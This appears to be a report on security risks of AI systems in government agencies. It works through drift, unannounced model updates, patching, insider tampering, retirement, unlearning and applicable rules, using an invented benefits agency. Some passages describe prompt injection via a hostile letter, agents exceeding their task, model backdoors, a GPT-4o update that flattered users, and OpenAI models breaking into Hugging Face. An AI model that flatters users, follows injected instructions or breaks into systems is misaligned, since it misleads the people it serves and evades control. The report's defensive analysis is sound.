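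Authorisation can still be very useful, because few agencies could assess a large cloud company on their own. But Exchange Online had been authorised years before the signing-key theft. The review board recommended updating FedRAMP and creating a process for special reviews of authorised services after especially serious incidents.

### Is a split system worth the trouble?

The main argument for splitting the claims assistant is that the supplier never gets most of the data, whereas an all-cloud system would store all 2 million files with the supplier. If staff ask 20,000 questions a day, each about one file, prompts kept for 30 working days can contain text from at most 600,000 files. Each prompt would include only a few passages. If the supplier deletes prompts immediately, a later theft from its systems would expose almost nothing.

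| | All in the cloud | Split | All on the agency's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in at the supplier exposes | Every case file | Retained prompts and answers | No case files |
| A break-in at the agency exposes | Whatever stolen logins can open | The case files, and possibly the cloud half | Everything |
| Who repairs the software | Mostly the supplier | Both | The agency |
| If the supplier has an outage | Staff lose the assistant and the files | Staff lose the assistant | Nothing stops |
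| A foreign order to the supplier can reach | Every case file | Retained prompts and answers | No case files |
| Choice of models | Anything on sale | Anything on sale | Open-weight or specially licensed models |

A split assistant will usually fail more often, because it needs both halves. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are up 99.8% of the time:

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

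If a system needs both agency servers and the cloud, and each is down about 9 hours a year, the expected downtime doubles to about 17.5 hours. The agency may accept this if caseworkers can still open files by hand when the cloud fails. Using several clouds can reduce dependence on one supplier, which *NIST Warns of Unique Security Risks in Multi-Cloud Environments* (Coker, 2026) describes as a key security advantage. But this helps only if one cloud can take over from another. If the system needs all of them at once, each added cloud makes an outage more likely.

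Keeping everything local isn't automatically safer. On 6 December 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Exchange flaw, which attackers were already using. *Microsoft Warns of Exploited Exchange Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the flaw lets someone without an account read a victim's mail or send mail in the victim's name. *Exchange Webmail Zero-Day Under Attack, and the Fix Got Removed in July* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that it affects the version organisations run themselves, not Exchange Online, and that no permanent fix was available. For temporary protection, Microsoft relied on a measure it had introduced in May and told administrators to remove in July.

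Exchange has therefore had a serious failure in each arrangement: the signing-key theft in the cloud, the shared identity in hybrid set-ups and the December 2026 flaw on local servers. Only the signing-key theft has publicly known government victims, but that doesn't show local servers are safer, because break-ins at separate agencies may never become public, while one theft from a cloud company can affect hundreds of customers and lead to an official inquiry.

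The best choice depends partly on who would maintain the local half. An agency with too few people to repair its own servers promptly may be safer entirely in the cloud, unless the law or the sensitivity of its records rules that out. An agency with a capable team benefits most from a split if the local half holds records that the cloud rarely needs and can't fetch. In the original claims assistant, the cloud can't fetch files because the agency's own software selects the passages. Separate administrator accounts for each half would stop one stolen login from giving access to both.

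The old mail server is much harder to justify once the mailboxes have moved to the cloud. Keeping it protects no data that isn't already there, and it gives an intruder a possible way in. CISA recommended that agencies disconnect the last Exchange server left after such a move.

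## What goes wrong during updates, long use and retirement?

The old mail server on the invented benefits agency's network was probably safe enough when staff installed it, but it became a weakness because everything around it changed. An approved AI system can become a weakness in the same way. Before launch, the agency tests the current model on current claims and against known software flaws, but the model, the claims and the list of known flaws all keep changing afterwards.

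### Drift

Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as live data diverge from the data a model was built on. The NSA and its partner agencies call it natural and expected, and warn that small early losses can grow until they are hard to correct.

Suppose the invented agency scores claims for fraud with a model it trained when 70% of claims arrived online and 30% on paper. Two years later the split is even. Lenders have long measured such changes in their credit-scoring data with the population stability index (PSI):

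PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new ÷ old)

| Type of claim | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 70% | 50% | −0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70) = 0.067 |
| Paper | 30% | 50% | 0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.30) = 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate shift and anything higher a large one. The PSI measures how far the data have moved, not how much harm the shift does. If the model scores 98% of online claims correctly but only 90% of paper ones, its overall accuracy falls from 95.6% to 94%, which is 160 more wrong scores in every 10,000 claims. If it scores both kinds equally well, its accuracy doesn't change, but the PSI is still 0.17.

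The index also can't detect a change in what the right answer is. If the government raises the rent limit, the mix of claims may stay the same and leave the index at zero, while the model goes on flagging rents that are now allowed. In April 2020, a similar problem led the hospital at the University of Michigan, a public university, to switch off a model that warned of sepsis. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and a fever no longer pointed to a bacterial infection as it had before (Finlayson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021). Zillow's pricing model also depended on past patterns that stopped holding, and NCSC-IE puts the company's losses at around $300 million.

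To check whether accuracy has fallen, staff must work out the correct answer for a sample of live claims. With 500 claims from each period, the agency would often miss a fall from 95.6% to 94%, because chance can produce a gap of that size. It would usually detect the fall with about 3,000 claims from each period.

Drift can be sudden, although the NSA's rule of thumb is that slow change points to drift and sudden change to an attack. In one of the NSA's own examples of drift, another system starts sending distances in kilometres instead of miles, so the model's inputs change overnight with no attacker involved. A supplier's update can have the same effect.

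### Updates under an unchanged name

An agency's software calls a model by name, and the supplier can often reassign that name to a newer version. The agency's requests then go to the newer version without any change to the agency's code.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said afterwards that its tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time. If a caseworker had asked such a model whether her doubts about a claim were reasonable, it might have agreed with her regardless of what was in the file.

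A change that causes no problems for people can also break software. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of the code it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had mostly added formatting marks around the code. A person would ignore these, but a program that expected only code would fail.

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave people potentially harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE attributes the fault to a move to generative AI that was not followed by enough testing or risk assessment. The charity said its supplier had not consulted it about the change. There appears to be no equally well-documented case from a public body. Such cases may exist but go unrecognised, because an agency that doesn't know about an update would probably blame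 bad answers on the model's ordinary mistakes.

An agency can ask for a dated version of a model that the supplier promises not to alter. This only delays the change, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. The promise may not cover the filters and other software around the model, which can also change its answers.

The invented agency could detect unannounced changes by sending the same 300 made-up claims to the claims assistant every night. At 5,000 tokens a claim and $5 per million tokens, this costs $7.50 a night. Models often vary their wording, so staff would first need to learn how many decisions normally differ from one night to the next. If two usually differ and one morning 25 do, something has changed. Comparing the answers one by one is better than counting correct ones, because a new version could get ten claims wrong that the old one got right, fix ten others and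 keep the same score.

The agency's own changes also require new tests. The NSA and its partners say that testing is necessary each time new data or user feedback goes into a model. If caseworkers' corrections feed back into the fraud model every month, the agency needs to test the updated model each time.

### Patching

The software around a model needs repairs throughout its life, and there is now less time to make them. The table's data on public bodies comes from the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*. The data from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations of all kinds comes from CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, and the data on attackers comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

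| What the figure measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies, median time to fix flaws in internet address records | 50 days | 8 days |
| UK public bodies, median time to fix other flaws | 53 days | 32 days |
| Organisations in general, median time to fix flaws that attackers are known to use | 32 days | 43 days |
| Attackers, average time from patch to first use of a flaw | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |

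The British headline improvement of 84% applies only to address records. A flaw in a model server would fall under "other flaws", where the improvement was about 40%. The British times also start when the monitoring service alerts the public body, so they leave out any time the flaw existed before the alert.

The negative number for attackers means that, on average, they used a flaw a week before a patch existed. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could lower it a lot. Prompt patching still helps. Mandiant, a Google security company, found that at least two groups exploited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards. Prompt patching would have stopped those three.

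Attackers began exploiting a Langflow flaw within a day of the public warning, and Sysdig saw them do so on decoy servers it runs to attract them. Six internet addresses tried the flaw within 48 hours, and four of them probably belonged to one operator. This is good evidence that someone will soon try to break into an exposed server, but it doesn't show how many real servers attackers got into.

AI has increased the number of repairs. Dudley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April 2026, faster than Microsoft could fix them. Many agencies use SharePoint to store the documents that their AI office assistants search.

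#### Three days to fix the worst flaws

CISA (2026) responded with a directive on 10 June that tells US federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and put off the rest. It ranks each flaw by whether the affected machine is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four criteria, and must also check whether someone got in before the fix. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and points out that it assumes a patch or other remedy already exists.

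CISA sometimes sets a deadline for addressing a particular flaw. DiMolfetta (2026) reported such an order on Tuesday 27 October in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

Cloud suppliers that sell to US agencies face similar rules through FedRAMP. Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports a speech by FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Some companies had said they lacked the resources to deal with a known, exploitable flaw exposed to the internet within days, and Waterman told them, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". Suppliers must start reducing the risk from the most serious flaws within two or four days,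 depending on the possible harm. They can do this without a patch, for instance by taking the affected service off the internet.

Waterman announced no new penalties, but FedRAMP (2026) had already said in a June notice that it would revoke the certification of any service not following its new rules after 7 March 2027. The notice made the rules mandatory from 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned. In the same notice, FedRAMP said the monthly scans that most certified services relied on were insufficient. It is unknown how strictly FedRAMP will enforce the rules, and revoking a widely used service's certification would cause trouble for the agencies that depend on it.

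Some suppliers have failed at the much simpler step of receiving messages. In another notice, FedRAMP (2026) says its messages about an earlier CISA emergency directive systematically failed to reach suppliers because of poorly maintained inboxes.

Fast patching conflicts with careful testing. Three days is enough to install a repair to the model server and check that the claims assistant still works, but probably not to repeat every test on a new model. An agency should get its supplier to agree to deliver security repairs and new models separately. If they come bundled, the agency has to either leave a known vulnerability unpatched or use a model it hasn't fully tested.

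### Insiders who change live data

Some changes come from people who are authorized to make them. In NCSC-IE's hypothetical electricity-grid scenario, a disgruntled employee of the grid operator alters records of past consumption. The forecasting system uses these records and predicts demand incorrectly, so some areas get too little power and others too much. The unstable grid also endangers maintenance technicians.

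Unlike someone who poisons training data, the employee may change only the model's inputs and leave the model itself untouched, so a check of the model file would find nothing wrong. NCSC-IE doesn't say how the employee avoids detection, but making the changes gradually would help. If he lowered the recorded evening demand by 1% a week, the figures would be almost 10% too low after ten weeks, and no single week would look unusual. Anyone applying the NSA's rule of thumb would mistake his sabotage for drift.

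The operator could catch him by comparing the records with something he can't edit, such as the meters' original readings. It could also keep the old values when someone changes past data, and require a second person to approve each change. Similarly, the invented benefits agency could compare a sample of case records with the scanned letters behind them.

Insiders have damaged government data, though the known cases don't involve AI. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged Muneeb Akhter, who had worked for a federal contractor, with deleting about 96 databases of government information soon after the company fired him and his twin brother. If the charge is right, he still had access after losing his job. Staff notice missing databases quickly, but a few altered figures in a working database could distort a model's output for months.

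### What retirement leaves behind

FedScoop put retired uses at 9% of the 2025 US federal AI inventory, or roughly 325 uses. That figure doesn't show whether agencies cleaned up the systems they stopped using. It can also be hard to follow one system over time, because some agencies don't keep the identification numbers that link its entries from year to year.

When the invented agency replaces its claims assistant and the fraud model, it could leave all of this behind:

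| What remains | How someone could misuse it | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Open any of 2 million case files | Cancel it on the day of the switch-off |
| Model key | Run prompts at the agency's expense | Cancel it with the supplier |
| Fine-tuned weights | Extract names and numbers from the training records | Destroy them, or keep one encrypted copy offline |
| Search index | Read passages from case files | Delete it, since the files remain |
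| Logs and chat histories | Read medical notes and staff questions | Keep what explains decisions and delete the rest |
| Test data | Read real claims that developers copied | Delete them |
| Supplier's copies and backups | Steal them without touching the agency | Get written confirmation of deletion |
| Old web address | Set up a fake claims page that looks official | Remove the address record |

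Address records are easy to forget. An old record may still point to cloud space that the agency used to rent, and a stranger who rents the same space can receive whatever claimants send there. The UK government warns that weak address records can send people to fraudulent sites.

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, so the contents may stay on the drive. The NSA and its partners recommend overwriting drives, or erasing them by another secure method, before they are reused or discarded. A government agency can't overwrite a cloud company's drives, but it can encrypt its data from the start and destroy the key at the end. This makes every copy unreadable, including backups the agency has forgotten, but only if the cloud company has no copy of the key.

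AI systems face a distinct risk in the weeks before they are switched off. In NCSC-IE's hypothetical water scenario, spies get into a monitoring system that its owner is about to replace and make it report clean water when the supply is contaminated. The system is still live, but staff attention and money have moved to its successor. Running both systems at once would help, because their readings would differ. NCSC-IE's real cases for this stage, Ray and Langflow, are weak evidence about retirement because both were current products with flaws.

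### Removing one person from a trained model

Even if staff delete a claimant's file and every letter to her, a model trained on those letters might still reproduce a phone number it had memorised. Each of the 100,000 letters in the agency's fine-tuning set adjusts many of the same weights, so no particular weights belong to one claimant. Staff therefore can't delete her data from the model the way they would delete her record from a database.

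Retraining without her letters certainly removes them. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues described a way to do this with less computing. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the agency made 20 parts and kept all of a claimant's letters in one, it would have to retrain only one model, on about 5,000 letters. But each model learns from less data, so accuracy may fall. Combining answers also works better for fraud scores than for letters, and the agency has to plan for this method before training.

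Other unlearning methods adjust the finished model. They typically train it to give the unwanted text a lower probability while keeping its other abilities. Researchers who tested these methods in 2024 found that much of the information often survived:

- Shi and colleagues tested eight methods. Most could reduce word-for-word repetition, but all except one left strong signs of which texts the model had trained on. Many also damaged the model's general ability and coped badly with repeated requests.
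- Zhang and colleagues looked at methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware.
- Deeb and Roger retrained "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts and then asked about others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

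Newer methods may do better, but an agency would need strong evidence before telling a claimant that it had removed her details, because a model that no longer answers one question may still answer a reworded one. US regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by ordering companies to destroy whole models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

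### Deletion and public records

A public body can't simply delete everything when it retires a system. US federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. Irish departments need authorisation under the National Archives Act 1986 to destroy theirs. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but Article 17 makes exceptions for legal obligations, official tasks and archiving in the public interest. A claimant therefore may not be able to make the agency erase its decision on her claim.

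These duties are easier to reconcile with security if the agency separates records from spare copies. To explain a decision, it needs the caseworker's question, the assistant's answer, the versions of the documents and model that produced the answer, and the name of whoever decided. It doesn't need the search index or a developer's test copies for this. If its records schedule allows, the agency can move the records to an archive that few people can open, set a date for destroying them, and delete the rest.

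The fraud model's weights are harder to classify. A claimant who appeals against an investigation may want an expert to run the model on her case again, so the agency has a reason to keep one copy until the appeal period ends. Because that copy may contain other claimants' details, it should be encrypted and kept offline. The agency doesn't have this choice with a rented model, because the supplier may already have withdrawn the version that produced the answer. In that case, the log is the only evidence of the answer the caseworker received.

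A lawsuit can also suspend deletion, as it did for OpenAI's chat records in 2025. Lawyers and archivists may need months to decide which records to keep. No records law requires passwords to keep working, so the agency can cancel the accounts and keys without waiting for that decision.

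## Do agencies have the defences these risks call for?

Closing a retired assistant's accounts is ordinary security work that US federal agencies already have to do. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls they must follow, includes disabling accounts that nobody needs. Rules are less settled for newer problems, such as testing whether a model will follow an instruction hidden in a landlord's letter. Governments and standards bodies have begun to write such rules, but most are still drafts, voluntary or postponed.

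### Which rules bind

| Rule or standard | Who has to follow it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, general security controls | US federal agencies, for most systems | In force |
| CISA's binding directives | US federal civilian agencies | In force |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 on AI use | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | Issued in April 2025 |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Nobody | Outline of the first one, January 2026 |
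| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Nobody | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| European standard ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Published |
| EU AI Act, security of high-risk systems | Mainly the systems' suppliers | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

An overlay is a selection from the catalogue's thousand or so controls, adapted to one kind of system. NIST planned to publish a first draft overlay for AI early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still said that NIST "will develop" them. NIST has got no further than a discussion outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers AI that makes predictions. That would help the invented benefits agency with its fraud model, but the claims assistant and the agent, which read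 strangers' letters, belong under other overlays that are still planned. Even the finished overlays will be optional, since NIST says organisations can use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

The Cyber AI Profile is broader. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

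ETSI, a European standards body, has finished its standard, so an agency could write it into a contract today. It sets out 13 principles across the same five stages of a system's life that NCSC-IE uses. Meeting it doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act, because a standard has that legal effect only once the European Commission lists it for the purpose. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the Act.

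Article 15 of the AI Act sets an unusually specific security duty, requiring high-risk systems to have suitable protection against data poisoning, tampered models, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The invented claims agent would probably count as high-risk, but the original assistant might not, because the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work.

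In the meantime, the GDPR requires Irish bodies to apply appropriate security to personal data, whatever software processes it. NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services, will add duties to assess risks and report incidents, but NCSC-IE was still waiting for the Irish law that would put it into effect.

In the United States, M-25-21 comes closest to a binding rule on AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies must identify "high-impact" uses, such as those that affect privacy or access to benefits, and assess each one before deployment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements after a written risk assessment. If the benefits agency were American, its claims agent would almost certainly count as high-impact, but the agency would still have to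 work out for itself which attacks to test.

President Trump signed a newer order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it deals mostly with government networks in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, which include making the security of military and national security systems a priority within 30 days and issuing binding directives for civilian systems. CISA issued its directive on patching eight days after the order. The directive sets deadlines according to risk, as Smith reports, and applies to an AI model server just as it does to a mail server.

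### What Irish public bodies say

NCSC-IE sent its survey to 77 representatives of public bodies. Twelve (16%) replied, from eight government departments and four agencies.

| Answer | Respondents, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Have policies and some basic security controls for AI | 9 |
| Worry about shadow AI | 11, of whom 7 are very concerned |
| Plan to try new AI tools within a year | 7 |
| Plan to expand their use of existing tools | 6 |
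| Plan to add security controls within a year | 3 |
| Have trouble with data quality | 7 |
| Have concerns about data protection | 7 |
| Lack access to staff with the right skills | 6 |

NCSC-IE reports the first two results as "three-quarters" and "more than 90%", but these figures are less reliable than they sound because only 12 of the 77 people surveyed replied. Nine of the 12 had basic controls, so the true share among all 77 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 65 had them, to 96%, if all of them did. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 43% to 95%.

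The respondents chose to reply, so they weren't a random sample. Someone whose department has no AI policy may be less keen to fill in a form from the national cyber security centre, in which case the nine out of twelve is too high. The answers are also self-reports from the people responsible, and "some basic security controls" could mean anything from a blocked website to a tested system.

Four more respondents planned new tools than planned new controls. This fits the worry that agencies are adopting AI faster than they are securing it, but it is weak evidence because the difference is so small and some respondents may already have the controls they need. The survey is more useful as a list of what a dozen officials find difficult. NCSC-IE also interviewed a selection of public bodies, and it concluded from the survey and interviews that few organisations have monitoring designed for AI.

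### What auditors find

Auditors have more access than survey researchers do, but their recent work on AI mostly covers guidance and management. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that OMB's government-wide guidance does not fully address the main privacy risks of AI. GAO asked experts to identify the challenges and selected ten. According to HSToday's *GAO*, the guidance gives direction on two of them, staff skills and expanding AI use with privacy protections in place, but does not fully address the other eight. It also does not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider when they write their own policies. An agency could therefore follow the guidance without checking whether its fine-tuned model repeats claimants' phone numbers.

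A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from buying AI. Lyskawa's *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (2026) reports that they don't do so systematically, despite White House guidance. One office may spend months getting a supplier to agree to delete the office's prompts, while another signs the same supplier's standard terms.

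The findings on ordinary security are more worrying. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that an independent review of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps in their defences. Departments also had at least 228 outdated systems and didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

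American auditors say that federal agencies haven't taken the security steps they were told to take for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, adds that hackers attacked such equipment in the water sector in the summer of 2026. The audits weren't about AI, but an AI system in agencies like these would rely on the same networks and overstretched staff.

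### Five frameworks and ten causes of failure

Agencies often build their security programmes around published frameworks, so they may lack defences that the frameworks leave out. Salahuddin and colleagues at the University of New South Wales looked for such gaps in five frameworks. Three cover security or IT management in general (NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and COBIT), and two cover AI (NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001).

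The researchers first reviewed academic papers and official advice for ways in which AI leads to security failures in public bodies. They kept ten causes that were specific to AI and that they could trace to documented evidence and to a particular institutional weakness. They then read each framework and rated its coverage of each cause. "Full" meant explicit controls or lines of responsibility, "partial" meant general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt heavily, and "none" meant nothing relevant. The table counts their ratings, with the causes in plainer words:

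| Cause of failure | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI tools without approval | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Security teams get more alerts than they can check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Staff adopt AI faster than the agency can write rules | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Security teams are too small for the extra work | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Nobody can explain how the AI reached an answer | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| No unit is responsible for how staff use AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |
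| Staff know too little about AI | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Purchasing rules ignore AI's particular risks | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Data go to platforms in other countries | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A break-in at a supplier exposes its customers | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Only 6 of the 50 ratings are "full", and 21 are "none". All five frameworks are rated "none" for shadow AI, because they provide no way to detect it, no register of approved uses and no rules for dealing with it.

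The responsibility gap is a subtler problem. An agency's IT, security, legal and purchasing teams each have a defined job, and none of those jobs may cover a caseworker pasting a letter into a chatbot. If the letter leaks, each team can reasonably say that preventing it wasn't its responsibility. Salahuddin and colleagues say that no framework addresses this gap, but in their table they rate coverage of it as "partial" in all five. The ratings fit their explanation better than that claim does, since each framework deals with accountability in general terms.

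The rating for explaining AI decisions contains another slip. The paper attributes an "Explain function" to NIST's AI framework, but the framework has only four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which the paper itself lists.

The researchers acknowledge the study's larger limits. It is a conceptual analysis, and the ratings are their own judgements, made without a formal coding process. They have not yet checked the ten causes through interviews or case studies. The causes may also be a poor fit for military and intelligence agencies.

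A search for AI-specific wording can also miss general controls that work against AI risks. ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on preventing data leaks, which applies whether someone uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT or sends it to a private email account. The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority responded to its leak by restricting downloads and blocking uploads, neither of which required an AI framework. The "none" for shadow AI is therefore fair as a description of the texts, but an agency that follows them would have more protection than it suggests.

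### Does AI need controls of its own?

One view is that ordinary security, done well, covers most of the risk. NCSC-IE advises public bodies to build AI into their existing security processes rather than manage it in isolation, and the six agencies that wrote the guidance on agents give similar advice. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is organised around the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework. Supporters can point out that an AI system runs on servers, accounts and keys like any other, and that a separate AI security team could make it less clear who is responsible for a leak.

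The opposing view is that some weaknesses come from the model, where the usual remedies don't work. A programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw, but nobody can patch a model so that it never mistakes text it is reading for an instruction. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and finds that NIST's general guidelines on responding to security incidents need updating. It also calls for work on how to collect evidence and how to divide responsibilities when an incident involves a developer, an agency and its users.

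The usual response might fail. Suppose the invented claims agent sends a claimant's medical notes to a stranger. A security team that treats this as a normal break-in would cancel the keys and rebuild the server from a clean copy. But if an instruction in a scanned letter caused the leak, the letter would still be in the file, and the rebuilt agent would read it again.

NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof that supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It strengthens the case against relying on one round of tests before launch, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because ordinary software needs continual monitoring and repair too.

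The two sides disagree less about particular risks than about where to start. Sorted by the evidence on each risk, the picture looks like this:

| Risk | Which side the evidence favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff upload files to public chatbots | Ordinary security | Download limits, blocked uploads and approved tools all apply |
| An assistant finds files that too many staff can open | Ordinary security | The fault is in the permissions |
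| Stolen keys, unpatched servers, malicious packages | Ordinary security | Attackers use the same methods on other software |
| Weak links between agency servers and the cloud | Ordinary security | The known failures involved logins and settings |
| Runaway bills | Mostly ordinary security | Spending and request limits work, but the agency must also count tokens |
| Accounts and logs left after retirement | Ordinary security | Staff can cancel or delete them |
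| Prompt injection | Both | Training and filters lower the success rate, but ordinary limits on tools contain the damage |
| Agents that exceed their task | Both | Narrow permissions help, but only tests of behaviour show how a model uses the rest |
| Extraction of training data | Special controls | File permissions don't apply to what a model has memorised |
| Backdoors in model weights | Special controls | A hash detects a swapped file, not a model that was poisoned before release |
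| Drift and unannounced model changes | Special controls | The software can work perfectly while the answers get worse |

Almost all known government leaks and break-ins fall in the ordinary rows, so agencies have good reason to start there. That record doesn't justify ignoring the other rows, because a poisoned model or a successful extraction could easily go unnoticed. The first view also depends heavily on the condition "done well", which the British and American audits suggest many agencies don't meet.

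The defences an agency needs also depend on what it lets the system do. The original claims assistant only finds documents, so permissions, patches and key management would remove most of its risk. The agency should test the agent with hostile letters before launch, even if its ordinary security is excellent. No finished NIST standard provides such a test yet. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, and it is accepting comments until 18 December.

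### Is adoption outrunning security?

Officials who favour rapid adoption argue that delay also has drawbacks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the president's 2025 AI plan called for removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. Federal agencies gave GAO more practical reasons. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to automate parts of medical imaging, and the health department wants to spot polio outbreaks by searching publications. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies that GAO studied in 2025 said that existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, could hinder adoption.

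There is also a security argument for adopting AI quickly. Attackers already use AI, and an agency that waits for perfect rules may face them with slower tools. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) describes a survey of 111 national security practitioners in which respondents named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to confronting AI-driven threats. The survey concerned threats from other people's AI, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a benefits office should adopt its own. Slow adoption may also leave staff using personal chatbot accounts.

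Critics reply that people who are already busy have to defend each new tool. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, makes this case about GenAI.mil, to which the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. He argues that more users mean more passwords, stored files and connections for a foreign service to attack. He is most worried about users' habits. People tend to disclose more to a chatbot than to a person or a form, and he expects them to grow careless as using one becomes routine. He doubts that training can prevent this among millions of users.

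Cody's article is an opinion piece and does not measure carelessness on GenAI.mil. He accepts that the rollout has not yet caused a catastrophic breach. But there is other evidence that the defenders are stretched. PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) reports that CISA is turning to "ruthless" prioritisation because of new AI duties and a depleted workforce.

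The critics are right that adoption has moved faster than the guidance written for it. NIST proposed its AI overlays in August 2025 and had not issued a public draft of any of them 14 months later. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and had reached more than 1.7 million users by early September 2026, according to Cody. It is harder to say whether adoption has outpaced security, since GenAI.mil also had to meet the Pentagon's general rules for cloud services.

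Counts of AI uses can make the gap look wider than it is. GAO found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, but 159 of the 282 were still at the planning, purchasing or development stage. Safeguards are easiest to add at those stages, provided that staff have time to add them.

The risk depends on what each system can access and do, but much of the argument treats adoption as one decision. The invented benefits agency could give all 4,000 staff an approved chatbot within weeks, which would probably reduce its exposure if many of them already use personal accounts. It could still keep the claims agent away from payments until the agent had passed a test with hostile letters and the security team had enough people to monitor it.
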